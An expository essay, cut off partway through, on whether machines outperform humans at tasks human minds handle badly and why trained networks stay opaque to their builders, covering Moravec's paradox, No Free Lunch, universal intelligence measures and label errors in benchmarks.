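# Machine performance on tasks that human minds handle badly, and whether such machines stay opaque to their builders

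## What the question asks and the terms it needs

People and computers are good at different tasks. A person can recognize a friend in a crowd at a glance but needs paper to multiply two ten-digit numbers, which a pocket calculator does instantly. The pattern of tasks that a mind or machine does well, badly or not at all is its *cognitive profile*. A machine is *superhuman* at a stated task if it does better than the best people under stated conditions. Some machines with unhuman profiles are now superhuman at particular tasks, but their *builders*, the people who design and train them, often cannot explain how they get their results. This matters in practice because mathematicians now use such machines to help with hard problems in topology, geometry and combinatorics, as *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) describes.

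It is tempting to run all this together into a single story about human weakness and inscrutable machines. The story contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- People are weak at some tasks that need not be hard. A task is *human-hard* if people do it badly because of how their minds are built, whether or not it takes much computation.
- Machines built differently do those tasks well.
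- The builders cannot understand the workings that succeed.

Human weakness does not guarantee a machine that does better. In 1873 William Shanks finished several years of hand calculation with 707 digits of π, and every digit past the 527th was wrong, as Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, recounts. People were as weak at long arithmetic then as they are now, but no machine of the day had got any further. (By 1989 a computer had passed a billion digits.)

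A machine can also outdo people at a task that takes long even for the machine. In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbours match. Their proof required checking 1,834 cases, which took a supercomputer over a month, so the program's success is poor evidence that the task was easy. Duede and Davey describe the program as doing what the two men might have done by hand, only faster and without tiring.

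Builders can also fail to understand a machine that does something everybody does well. Drawing a box around each cat in a photograph is easy for anyone, but algorithms did not match people at it until the 2010s, according to *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024). The algorithms that did were neural networks, and their builders cannot tell what methods they use just by inspecting them. The pocket calculator is the opposite case, since it is strong at arithmetic, where people are weak, and its designers understand everything it does.

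### Ten-digit multiplication and familiar faces

Long multiplication of two ten-digit numbers takes a hundred single-digit products, which a person or machine must then add in the right columns with the right carries. A nine-year-old can do any one of these steps, but keeping track of the partial results is hard. Psychologists call the mental store for such information working memory, and it is small. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* (Hitch, Allen and Baddeley, 2024) describes one part that holds speech, which loses its contents quickly unless the person silently rehearses them, and another that holds images, but only a few items at a time.

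Han, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Memory Updating and Mental Arithmetic*, measured how accuracy falls as mental multiplication gets harder. They gave 47 people, most of them students at a university in Taiwan, 80 multiplications to do in their heads with no time limit. Accuracy was 92% for two-digit numbers multiplied by one-digit numbers, 86% for three digits by one, and 73% for four digits by one. It was 60% for two digits by two, which takes at least five steps.

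The same people also took memory tests. In one, they held several digits in mind and updated them as small additions and subtractions appeared on a screen. Scores on this test tracked multiplication accuracy fairly closely (a correlation of 0.62), while scores for simply remembering letters or the positions of dots did not. In a second experiment, 53 people took a test without numbers, in which they followed dots as they turned clockwise or anticlockwise. It predicted accuracy about as well as the arithmetic test, though only on the harder problems. The difficulty therefore seems to come more from updating what memory holds than from knowing multiplication tables. These are correlations among students, and nobody in the study multiplied ten-digit numbers. Still, if five steps already produce 40% errors, a hundred products are far out of reach for most people.

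Some people are good at tasks that most human minds handle badly. Aaryan Shukla, an Indian teenager, has multiplied ten pairs of eight-digit numbers in his head in 2 minutes and 35.41 seconds, about fifteen and a half seconds a pair. He told Guinness World Records, for its page *Aaryan Shukla*, "I cannot explain what happens inside my head, I just do it naturally."

A computer can't explain how it multiplies either, but its designers can. One standard method works in binary. For every 1 in the first number, the circuit shifts a copy of the second number left to match that 1's position and adds it to a running total. A ten-digit number has at most 34 binary digits, so the circuit adds at most 34 copies, and it stores the running total exactly for as long as it needs to. Computers could do this in the 1950s. An engineer can point to the part responsible for each step and prove that the steps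 give the right product.

People, by contrast, recognize faces well but cannot fully explain how. The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi used faces to argue that people know things they cannot tell. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) observed that any description we can give of a person would usually fit millions of others, yet we could pick that person out from all of them at a glance. The British police of the time tried to solve this problem with a file of 550 facial features, from which a witness chose eyes, lips and chins to build a likeness, but the result still served only as one clue among others. Riding a bicycle depends on the same sort of knowledge. A cyclist may have no idea, or a wrong idea, of how he keeps his balance and still ride without difficulty.

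Polanyi's explanation was that we rely on the details while attending to the whole, and that we lose the whole when we attend to the details instead. He called this tacit knowing. It is a claim about what the knower can report. Polanyi allowed that an outside investigator might work out some of the muscular acts that keep a cyclist upright, though he thought such studies would always be incomplete. Tacit knowledge is therefore hard to write down, but this does not prove that nobody could discover how it works.

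### Moravec's paradox

Computers easily do much that people find hard, such as multiplication, but struggle with many tasks people find easy, such as recognizing faces. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. The contrast had come as a shock. By 1965 programs could prove geometry theorems and solve calculus problems about as well as college freshmen. But when laboratories attached cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table.

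Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain became efficient at both. Nobody thinks these skills remarkable, because every human being and most animals have them. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and "in an absolute sense, we're not very good at it". Moravec estimated that matching a single human retina would take a billion computations a second, the power of a leading supercomputer of the day, whereas an average computer was already a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic. On this view, people are bad at mental multiplication because the brain has no dedicated machinery for it and has to use slow, general machinery instead.

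*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human ability is itself specialised. We adapt very well to the kinds of tasks we evolved for and poorly to others, and we lack some abilities that other animals have, such as echolocation.

Many people in the field repeat the evolutionary explanation, but it remains a plausible hypothesis. Erdil thinks it captures something important but is inadequate as it stands. For example, basic communication is an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He would call a skill highly optimised only if it is old and doing it better brought large gains in survival and reproduction. He also argues that the paradox surprises us because we judge a task's difficulty by how far the best people outperform the average. People end up about equally good at skills that natural selection has strongly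 favoured, so muscle control looks easy and chess looks hard. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) borrows that idea to study the US labour market, using the spread in human performance as a proxy for evolutionary history. The proxy is convenient, but using it assumes the explanation more than it tests it.

Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, rejects both the claim that tasks hard for humans tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa, and the evolutionary explanation for it. He points out that nobody has drawn a fair sample of tasks and plotted human difficulty against machine difficulty. Countless tasks are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, and countless others appear hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers find neither kind interesting, and once those tasks are left out, the rest are bound to show an apparent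 inverse relation. He calls the evolutionary argument "highly dubious", partly because reasoning may depend on older abilities and may not be a separate skill. He also notes that computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until performance rose sharply around 2012.

The objection about sampling seems right, and it means the paradox fails as a forecasting rule. It matters much less for the question here, because the first two claims are worth investigating as long as some tasks differ in difficulty for humans and machines, and long multiplication is one such task.

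### Training in place of programming

The change in computer vision came from a different way of making the software. A programmer can write down the method for multiplication, but nobody can supply the rules for recognising faces, which is Polanyi's problem. Programmers get around this by training the software on examples.

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit adds up the numbers that reach it, transforms the total and passes the result on. Every connection between units has a *weight*, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The builders choose the layout of the network and give the weights starting values. They feed in examples with known answers, such as photographs with names attached,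 and compute the *loss*, a measure of how far the outputs are from the right answers. A learning algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Finally, the builders test the network on examples they held back.

The adjustment usually follows a rule called gradient descent:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

The slope is how fast the loss rises as that one weight increases, and the learning rate scales the step. The smallest possible network multiplies its input by a single weight, *w*. Suppose *w* starts at 1, and the training example pairs the input 2 with the answer 6. The output is 2, and the loss, measured as the square of the error, is 16. The slope is −16. With a learning rate of 0.1, *w* moves to 2.6, and the output rises to 5.2. The next step takes *w* to 2.92, and further steps bring it arbitrarily close to 3. The network has then learned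 to triple its input, without a programmer setting the weight to 3.

Anybody can see the method of a network with one weight. Large networks have billions, and though their builders can print them all out, the list is not a method that a person could state. Duede and Davey point out that the *training* of a network is so transparent that students in a first course often have to program it themselves, but the *trained* network is not. They imagine a network that has learned to judge whether a map needs only four colours, and has never yet been wrong. Its users might be able to say which map it was processing at a given moment, but in general they could not say how it was evaluating that map, whereas with Appel and Haken's program they could have said both.

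The builders know the training procedure in the sense that they know the rule for each step, as one might know the laws that govern the weather. But Stein and Raidl argue that how the weights change over a whole training run is poorly understood, and they list several effects in this process that surprised researchers and still need explaining.

In the paper that proposed the imitation game, Alan Turing (1950) suggested building a simple "child machine" and educating it. He predicted that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but thought the teacher might still be able to predict the machine's behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim is a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. His prediction has held up well, although he had little evidence for it, since his own experiments with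 a child machine had, by his account, not really succeeded.

### Two kinds of opacity

*Deep opacity and AI* (Müller, 2025) quotes a standard definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge. A process can therefore be opaque to one person and not to another. A customer may not know why her bank refused her a loan, for example, even though the bank could find out if it chose. Müller calls this shallow opacity, and it is a problem of power and disclosure. This report is about machines that are opaque to their own builders.

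Müller also observes that when people ask "why?" about a decision, they may want its causes or its justification. Because the two can differ, there are two kinds of opacity, one about causes and one about justification.

*Opacity of mechanism* means that nobody can say which internal steps produced an output. Crossword solvers experience this when a word comes to mind and they cannot say what brought it there, though the clue and the crossing letters show why it is right. Shukla likewise cannot say how he gets his answer when he multiplies, but anyone with a calculator can confirm it.

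*Opacity of reasons* means that nobody can say why an output is right, even if every step that produced it is known. A schoolchild who divides by a fraction turns it upside down and multiplies. He can recite these steps but often doesn't know why they give the correct answer. His teacher can explain why, so the reasons are opaque only to him, but opacity becomes a serious problem when nobody can explain them.

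The four colour proof falls somewhere between the child and the teacher. The mathematicians who produced it understood what the program did at each step, so the mechanism was clear. But the full argument is too long for any mathematician to survey, and people can reasonably disagree about whether "all 1,834 cases passed" is a reason why four colours are enough.

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) lists several rival schemes for classifying opacity, including Boge's distinction between how a network learns and what it learns, and Søgaard's between why it gives a certain output and why its weights took the values they did. These are mostly distinctions within mechanism. The same work describes computational reliabilism, the position that researchers can be justified in believing an AI system's results because the process that produces them is usually right. That may well be a good enough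 basis for acting on a result, but it reduces neither kind of opacity, because a record of past success doesn't show how the system reached a new answer or why that answer is correct.

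## Theoretical arguments about how general human minds are

If human minds could learn every task equally well, no task would be especially hard for humans, and machines could beat people only by working faster or longer. Some theorists think human minds are far from this general. Others think people are limited only by time and memory, and that paper and computers can extend both.

### LeCun against Hassabis

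Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people who call human intelligence general tend to treat two ideas as one. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can do many things, such as plan, move about and think abstractly. But the same adult cannot play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The second is that people can specialise in anything, so one becomes a surgeon, another a plumber and another a chess champion.

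They answer the second idea with the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time. Carlsen shows how far humans can adapt to chess, yet a program that plays much better than he does is not particularly hard to write. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess for a human being but not objectively, and that he impresses us because the people we compare him with are so much worse.

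LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, makes the same point in the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). He says that if our intelligence were general, nobody could buy a $30 gadget that beats them at chess. He attributes our weakness at chess to how brains are built. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that we lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

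Goldfeder and colleagues say people feel that their intelligence is general "because we can't perceive our blind spots, not because we lack them". LeCun made the point almost as a tautology in a talk that Columbia Engineering reported, saying that the problems we can imagine are just the problems we can imagine. Chess is an odd example because everybody now knows about that blind spot, which people found by building machines that played better. So people may still be able to discover weaknesses that they can't notice from the inside.

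Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence is the ability to act well in every environment that a computer could simulate. By general intelligence, Hassabis meant the ability to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He considers the human brain an approximate Turing machine, an idealised computer with a few simple rules and unlimited tape that can compute whatever any other computer can. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, and that the chess player Magnus Carlsen is not perfect because his memory and time are limited. But he found it striking that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

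Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine. They say that even if it were, people's finite memory, time and attention would still limit them to "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. A clerk who carried out a chess program by hand, one step a second, could in principle beat Carlsen. But a computer that runs a billion steps a second does in one second what would take the clerk about 32 years without sleep. Hassabis is right about a clerk with unlimited paper and unlimited life. However, calling a task human-hard is a claim about people under ordinary conditions, so the constraints matter here. It remains unsettled whether anything about people in particular follows from the "tiny sliver".

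### No Free Lunch

Both sides appeal to the No Free Lunch theorems, which the computer scientist David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, some of them with William Macready. In one version, a learner sees the answers to some yes/no questions and has to guess the rest. Among all the possible sets of answers to the unseen questions, exactly half have "yes" for any given question and half have "no", so any guess is right in half of the sets. Averaged over all the sets, every learner therefore scores 50% on unseen questions, the same as random guessing, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*.

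Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example with numbers. A rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into another number in the same range. We learn that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. What does it do to 0? Most people would say that it gives 0. But 19^16 rules fit the three observations, about 288 quintillion, and each of the nineteen possible answers has an equal share of them. One such rule is

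x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

where the arithmetic wraps round to 0 after 18, as on a clock. It fits all three observations and turns 0 into 9. Nothing in the data favours the plainer rule. A learner that prefers it must bring the preference along, and researchers call such a preference an *inductive bias*.

In the interview with Manyika, LeCun concludes from this that no intelligence can be completely general, because any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "general learning" is meaningless unless one specifies which tasks a learner will face and how often.

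The objection is that nobody faces all possible rules equally often. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that if we did, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption of equal frequency absurd for any real situation, because our world is full of structure that a learner can exploit without knowing in advance what kind it will be.

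Goldblum and colleagues have some evidence that a single bias, towards simple patterns, seems to help with very different problems because real data mostly have simple patterns. They turned tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into images, and fed them to networks designed for photographs. The tables had no spatial layout for such a network to use, but the networks still fitted the correct labels more readily than random labels. When the language model GPT-3 was given sequences of numbers to continue, it assigned far higher probability to simple sequences than to complicated ones. Even untrained networks showed the same bias.

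This weakens Goldfeder and colleagues' inference from the theorem that specialised systems will beat general ones, and that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry. They may be right because a system with finite resources has to divide them among its tasks, but No Free Lunch does not establish the conclusion for tasks that share structure.

Wolpert thinks critics of the theorem have missed its purpose. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020), he says he meant the even spread over problems only as a mathematical tool, not as a description of the world. In his view, the theorem shows that a learner does well to the extent that its biases match the problems it meets. Pointing out that real problems aren't evenly spread doesn't identify those biases.

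Wolpert's best example concerns cross-validation, the standard way to choose between learning methods. One scientist tests several methods on examples held back from training and keeps whichever did best. A second scientist keeps whichever did worst. Over all possible problems, the second scientist wins as often as the first. Nobody would work the second way, and the reason must lie in some assumption about the world, but Wolpert thinks nobody has managed to write that assumption down.

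Past success can't supply the missing justification either. Ebtekar and colleagues show that learning which bias to have is itself a learning problem, so the theorem applies to it too. They illustrate this with a toy version of evolution, in which each creature has a fixed rule for turning numbers into numbers, answers one question a day, and dies at its first wrong answer. If the original population contained every possible rule in equal numbers, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Selection helps only if the population was already biased towards suitable rules. They suggest that real biology probably had such a bias, because simple molecular machinery computes some functions much more readily than others.

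The theorem implies that human learning depends on biases and must do badly where those biases mislead. It implies the same for every animal and every neural network, but it does not show whose biases fit more of the problems that actually arise.

### Counting what a finite mind can hold

Goldfeder and colleagues add that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of possible functions, a claim anyone can check by counting.

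A task with two yes/no inputs and one yes/no answer has four possible input combinations. A rule gives an answer for each combination, so there are 2^4, or 16, possible rules. With sixty inputs, there are 2^60 combinations, roughly 1.15 × 10^18, and 2^(2^60) possible rules. Specifying an arbitrary one of these rules takes one bit per combination, or about 10^18 bits. Sixty inputs is not many, since even an eight-by-eight grid of black and white dots has 64.

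Suppose that a mind can store 10^15 bits. The human brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 connections between its cells, according to Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, so this is one bit per connection at the upper figure. Such a mind can be in at most 2^(10^15) states, and it cannot represent more rules than it has states, so it has only about a thousandth of the storage it needs. Even a hundred bits per connection would not be enough.

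So the claim about people is true, but a machine is hardly better off. A memory of 10^15 bits can hold any rule with up to 49 inputs, and one a thousand times larger can hold any rule with up to 59. Each tenfold increase in memory adds only three or four inputs, so no finite machine can hold every rule with many more inputs than these.

People lose little by not learning the missing rules, because nearly all of them are patternless, meaning that no description of such a rule is much shorter than the full list of its answers. Goldblum and colleagues prove a related result for learning. If the labels in a data set are random and the data set is large enough, then with high probability no model of limited size can fit them much better than guessing. Showing that people are especially narrow would require a rule that has a short description and that a machine can learn but people cannot, and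 counting rules cannot identify one.

### A score over every computable environment

A better measure of generality would give more weight to tasks with structure. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed one. They picture an agent that sends actions to an environment and receives observations and rewards in return, and they score the agent by the formula

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

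- π is the agent. It can be a person, a program or anything else that chooses actions on the basis of what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game of chess or a game of guessing how coins will fall.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out a total reward of more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
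- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen reference computer.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

An environment's weight halves with each extra bit in its description. A ten-bit description gives a weight of 1/1,024, and a twenty-bit description gives about a millionth. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. They note that intelligence tests reward it too. A candidate who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 and answers 10 is marked correct, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits the sequence and continues it with 58.

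Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low on this measure. It earns a high reward in chess, a fairly complex environment with a small weight, and little reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude agent that keeps a table of the reward that followed each action. Nine times in ten, this agent picks the action that has done best so far, and otherwise it picks at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but it outranks Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities in a great many environments.

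Legg and Hutter do not know how high people would score on their measure of universal intelligence. They expect us to do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the brain is there to process signals from human sense organs, and they wonder whether our score would be much higher than that of some learning algorithms. Nobody can calculate our score, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity K of every environment.

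*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises two further difficulties. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the ones below that. The score also depends on the reference computer. If the reference computer had the rules of chess built in as a single instruction, chess would have a very short description and Deep Blue would rank much higher. Legg and Hutter reply that the difference is small for reasonable reference computers. But someone has to decide which computers are reasonable, and that decision affects how much each task counts, which is the kind of choice the formula was meant to avoid.

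Ebtekar and colleagues, including Marcus Hutter, accept the dependence and define simplicity relative to an "information vantage point", meaning everything the learner already has. To someone who knows *Hamlet* by heart, three words specify the whole text. If that is the right way to think about simplicity, a task can be simple for one kind of mind and complicated for another without either being mistaken.

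### Routes on a flat map

The travelling-salesman problem shows what this could mean in practice. The solver gets a set of points and must find the shortest round trip that visits each of them once. The number of possible trips grows very quickly as points are added, and computer scientists class the problem as hard. Drawing on experiments by psychologists, *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) reports that people still find nearly the best route by eye when the points are few and lie on a flat surface, and that the time they take grows roughly in line with the number of points. But when asked for the *longest* route, people do worse than one of the simplest rules, which is always to go to the farthest unvisited point. On very large puzzles, and on some where distances do not behave as they do on a map, they are often no better than random search.

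A program that finds the shortest trip from a table of distances can also find the longest, though it may take longer to run. Subtracting every distance from some large number gives a new table whose shortest trip is the longest in the old one. People can't make this switch by eye. Chollet's explanation is that we solve the shortest-route puzzle with perceptual strategies that rely on brain systems that evolved for navigating in two dimensions. He adds that people are excellent at fitting shapes together on a flat surface, much worse in three dimensions and effectively helpless in four. If he is right, the longest-route puzzle is a human-hard task.

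Chollet thinks human minds are general to some degree. He compares the mind with the body, which evolved for running on the savanna but can also climb Everest and play basketball. Mental and physical abilities both extend far beyond the conditions that produced them, because evolution favours adaptability, but neither is close to universal, since even a very fit person would not survive long on Venus.

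### Limits that machines escape

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, tries to derive the shape of human intelligence from three constraints.

People have limited time, so they must learn from little data. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would be killed before seeing that many, and a whole life provides well under a million hours of experience. Griffiths contrasts this with GPT-3, whose training text would take more than 5,000 years to read aloud without a break. People can learn from so little data because they start with strong inductive biases.

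Computation is limited too, because each person has only one brain, so people break problems into parts. Griffiths's example is the Rubik's cube. Computers have established that any scrambled cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, and the shortest solutions are stored in a huge lookup table. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves. They work through intermediate goals, such as finishing one side, and their whole method fits in a short booklet. The machine's solution is better, but the human one is easier to explain. Anybody can see how the machine picks a move, since it looks the move up in the table, but the table has so little structure that the only explanation for why a move is right may be that a search found it.

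Finally, human communication is limited. People cannot copy what they have learned directly into another person's head, and Griffiths sees language, teaching and scientific journals as ways to work around this limit.

Machines need not share any of these constraints. Their builders can give them more data and processors, and can copy what one system has learned into another. Griffiths expects such systems to lack some traits we associate with intelligence, since they don't need them. He argues that our limits also produced some of our strengths, including learning quickly from a few examples.

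Carlsmith lists the physical constraints behind all this, with figures for the brain and, partly following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for computers.

| Constraint | Human brain | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling frequency | At most some hundreds of times a second | About 2 billion cycles a second |
| Speed of signals | At most some hundreds of metres a second | 300 million metres a second, with optical links |
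| Size | Must fit inside the skull | Can fill a warehouse |
| Power | About 20 watts | As much as the site can supply |
| Reliability | Tires in hours, degrades over decades | Need not tire, and allows repairs and replacements |
| Copying | No direct copying | Easy to duplicate and edit |

Computers are also free of the brain's limits on memory and on how fast information can get in and out. This is a strong reason to expect machines to beat people at some tasks, but a weaker guide to which ones. Computers' signalling frequencies are about ten million times higher than the brain's, but a brain has some hundred billion cells working at once, so the speed ratio for a whole task may be very different. Extra speed also helps little with some tasks. If the work doubles with each item added, a machine ten million times faster can handle only 23 more items in the same time. The table also gives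 no basis for predicting that people are good at finding shortest routes and bad at finding longest ones.

### Against ranking minds on one line

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that machines can't be placed on a single scale as below, level with or above humans. They expect AI to be a *strange intelligence*, which combines superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman performance in others. Even within a single area, it sometimes combines superhuman insight with errors few people would make. Familiar intelligence, by contrast, has the pattern of strengths and weaknesses that we are used to.

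One argument is that "human-level" is a poor standard. It shifts over time. For example, people considered chess the height of intellect until a machine mastered it. The standard is also arguably unprincipled. Apes presumably have general intelligence even though they can't spell, so it is unclear why humans should be the yardstick rather than apes.

Their deeper argument is that any single score for a mind depends on how it is calculated. Calculating one would require dividing all cognitive work into types of task, deciding how much each type matters, measuring performance on every one, and combining the results. If some Model X does all this and gives a system a score of 3.56, there will always be a Model Y, about as plausible, that gives a very different score. Legg and Hutter's formula has this problem because its scores depend on the choice of reference computer.

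People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists explain this correlation by a general factor, *g*. A defender of the single line could cite IQ as evidence, but the correlation is among members of one species. Chollet observes that intelligence tests contain only tasks that people can do, since including others would be pointless, and that tests of running, swimming and throwing would likewise yield a general factor of physical fitness. Language models score above the human average on some IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it would plainly be wrong to infer that they have the other abilities such a score suggests in a person.

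Carlsmith sensibly objects that although intelligence has many dimensions, so does the quality of a house, and a mansion can still be preferable to a shack. If one mind were better than another at practically everything, we could rank them without agreeing on how much each ability counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is strongest when each is better than the other at some tasks, as with a person and a pocket calculator. In such cases, the only safe comparison is task by task.

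They argue that a single result, whether a blunder on an easy question or a brilliant score on one test, therefore does not prove whether a system has outstanding general intelligence. By the same reasoning, Carlsen's losses to a cheap device are poor evidence that humans are unintelligent.

### Truths beyond human concepts

The limits described so far concern how well people perform. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn proposed a more radical kind. He called a mind *cognitively closed* to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never bring it to understand that theory. A monkey, for example, can't even begin to understand the physics of electrons. McGinn saw no reason why humans should be the only species without such limits.

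McGinn thought human minds cannot understand how the brain produces consciousness, though he argued that some natural property of the brain must explain it. When we examine our own minds, we find consciousness but not its dependence on the brain, and when we examine brains, we find only cells and chemistry. If all our concepts come from these two sources, none of them will capture the link between the brain and consciousness. He thought a different kind of mind might find that link obvious.

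The physicist David Deutsch rejects this way of thinking. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he describes people as "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone can explain. Like Hassabis, he starts from universal computation. He argues that a brain can differ from another computer in speed and memory, and that people can make up for limits in both with writing and machines. Deutsch thinks that claiming part of the world would still be beyond us amounts to saying it has no explanation, which is no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

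The weak point in this argument is the step from computing to understanding. A clerk who carries out a chess program by hand may perform every step correctly without knowing why the final move is good. Deutsch can answer that understanding is a computation, so a universal computer with the right program would have it. But that leaves open whether a human brain could arrive at the right program for every subject, and a monkey's brain evidently does not arrive at the one for physics. Deutsch responds that people, unlike monkeys, crossed a threshold when they began to create explanations, and that there are no further thresholds. The reach of modern science gives this some support, but it is still an extrapolation from what people have understood so far to everything else.

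McGinn is in no better position, because working on a problem that humans can't solve feels the same as working on one that somebody will solve next year. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte said that people would never find out what the stars are made of. About 25 years later, chemists and physicists began to work it out from starlight. Comte's mistake was about evidence and McGinn's claim is about concepts, but both tried to locate a limit on human knowledge by reflection alone. Reflection can show that human minds probably have gaps, and a counting argument proves that every finite mind does. The only specific gap identified in this section is the longest-route puzzle, which psychologists found by testing people.

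## How human limits and biases distort the comparison

People write the questions for tests that compare humans with machines, supply the answers and decide what a good score means. Human limits can affect the result at each stage, sometimes favouring people and sometimes machines.

### Tests made of things people can do

In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) imagines a customer trying out a new AI that can't multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number. Its makers explain that they built a human-level AI, and most people can't do those things either.

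Few tests measure machine abilities that people lack. Yampolskiy compares us to the drunkard who searches for his keys under the street lamp because the light is better there. We call walking easy and playing the violin hard, and we leave out whatever no human can do, mostly because we have never thought of it, so such abilities add nothing to a machine's score. By 2020, for example, software could work out passwords from the sound of someone typing, an ability that no intelligence test measures.

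He also quotes a thought experiment of LeCun's in which a surgeon cuts an infant's optic nerve and reconnects its million fibres in a random but fixed order. Every signal still arrives, but LeCun is sure that the child would never see as well as other people, because the visual cortex relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring points of the image. A simple neural network that connects every unit to every input does not rely on this order and would learn equally well either way. The claim about the child is an untested conjecture, but if it is right, seeing through scrambled fibres is a human-hard task that ordinary tests of vision would never reveal.

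Yampolskiy suggests looking for less obvious human limits by estimating how fast people learn a given kind of material and showing that 120 years would not be enough to learn it. This would identify tasks that people learn too slowly, but not tasks they couldn't learn at any speed.

Many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, are also deliberately limited to tasks that people can do. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games released in March 2026, contains only games that people can solve. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of vision, includes only questions that passed a check that people could answer them. Such benchmarks are good for finding where machines fall short, but they can hardly show where people do. ARC-AGI-3 does compare the number of moves a machine needs with the number needed by people new to the game. However, *Frontier Models with Our Harness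 Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a score of 100% means being at least as efficient as the human baseline on every level, so a machine gains nothing by being far better.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Suppose people label 1,000 photographs and get 50 wrong. A machine that labels every photograph correctly will disagree with their labels 50 times and score 95%.

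Now a person takes the test. She is right about 940 of the 950 photographs that have correct labels. On the other 50 she makes the labeller's mistake 40 times, because those pictures tend to mislead people, and she gets the remaining ten right. The key gives her 980 marks, or 98%, although her real accuracy is 95%. She beats a perfect machine by three points. (If her mistakes were unrelated to the labeller's, she would lose marks on the bad labels too, and the machine would come out ahead.)

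Error rates of this size are normal. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, on average, across ten popular test sets, though correcting them did not change the ranking of the models. When systems are within a point of each other, however, a few percent of wrong labels can decide their order, according to *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which deals with choosing the right meaning of an ambiguous word.

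The problem gets much worse when builders make a test harder by keeping only the items that machines get wrong. Suppose a program names 98% of the 1,000 photographs correctly, whatever their labels say. It misses 19 of the 950 with good labels. Of the 50 with bad labels, it names 49 correctly, and the key marks all 49 wrong. (Let its one real mistake there match the label.) The builder keeps these 68 failures as a "hard" test, and 49 of them, or 72%, have the wrong label. The general rule is

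share wrong afterwards = share wrong before × share of the mislabelled items kept ÷ share of all items kept

which here is 0.05 × 0.98 ÷ 0.068 = 0.72.

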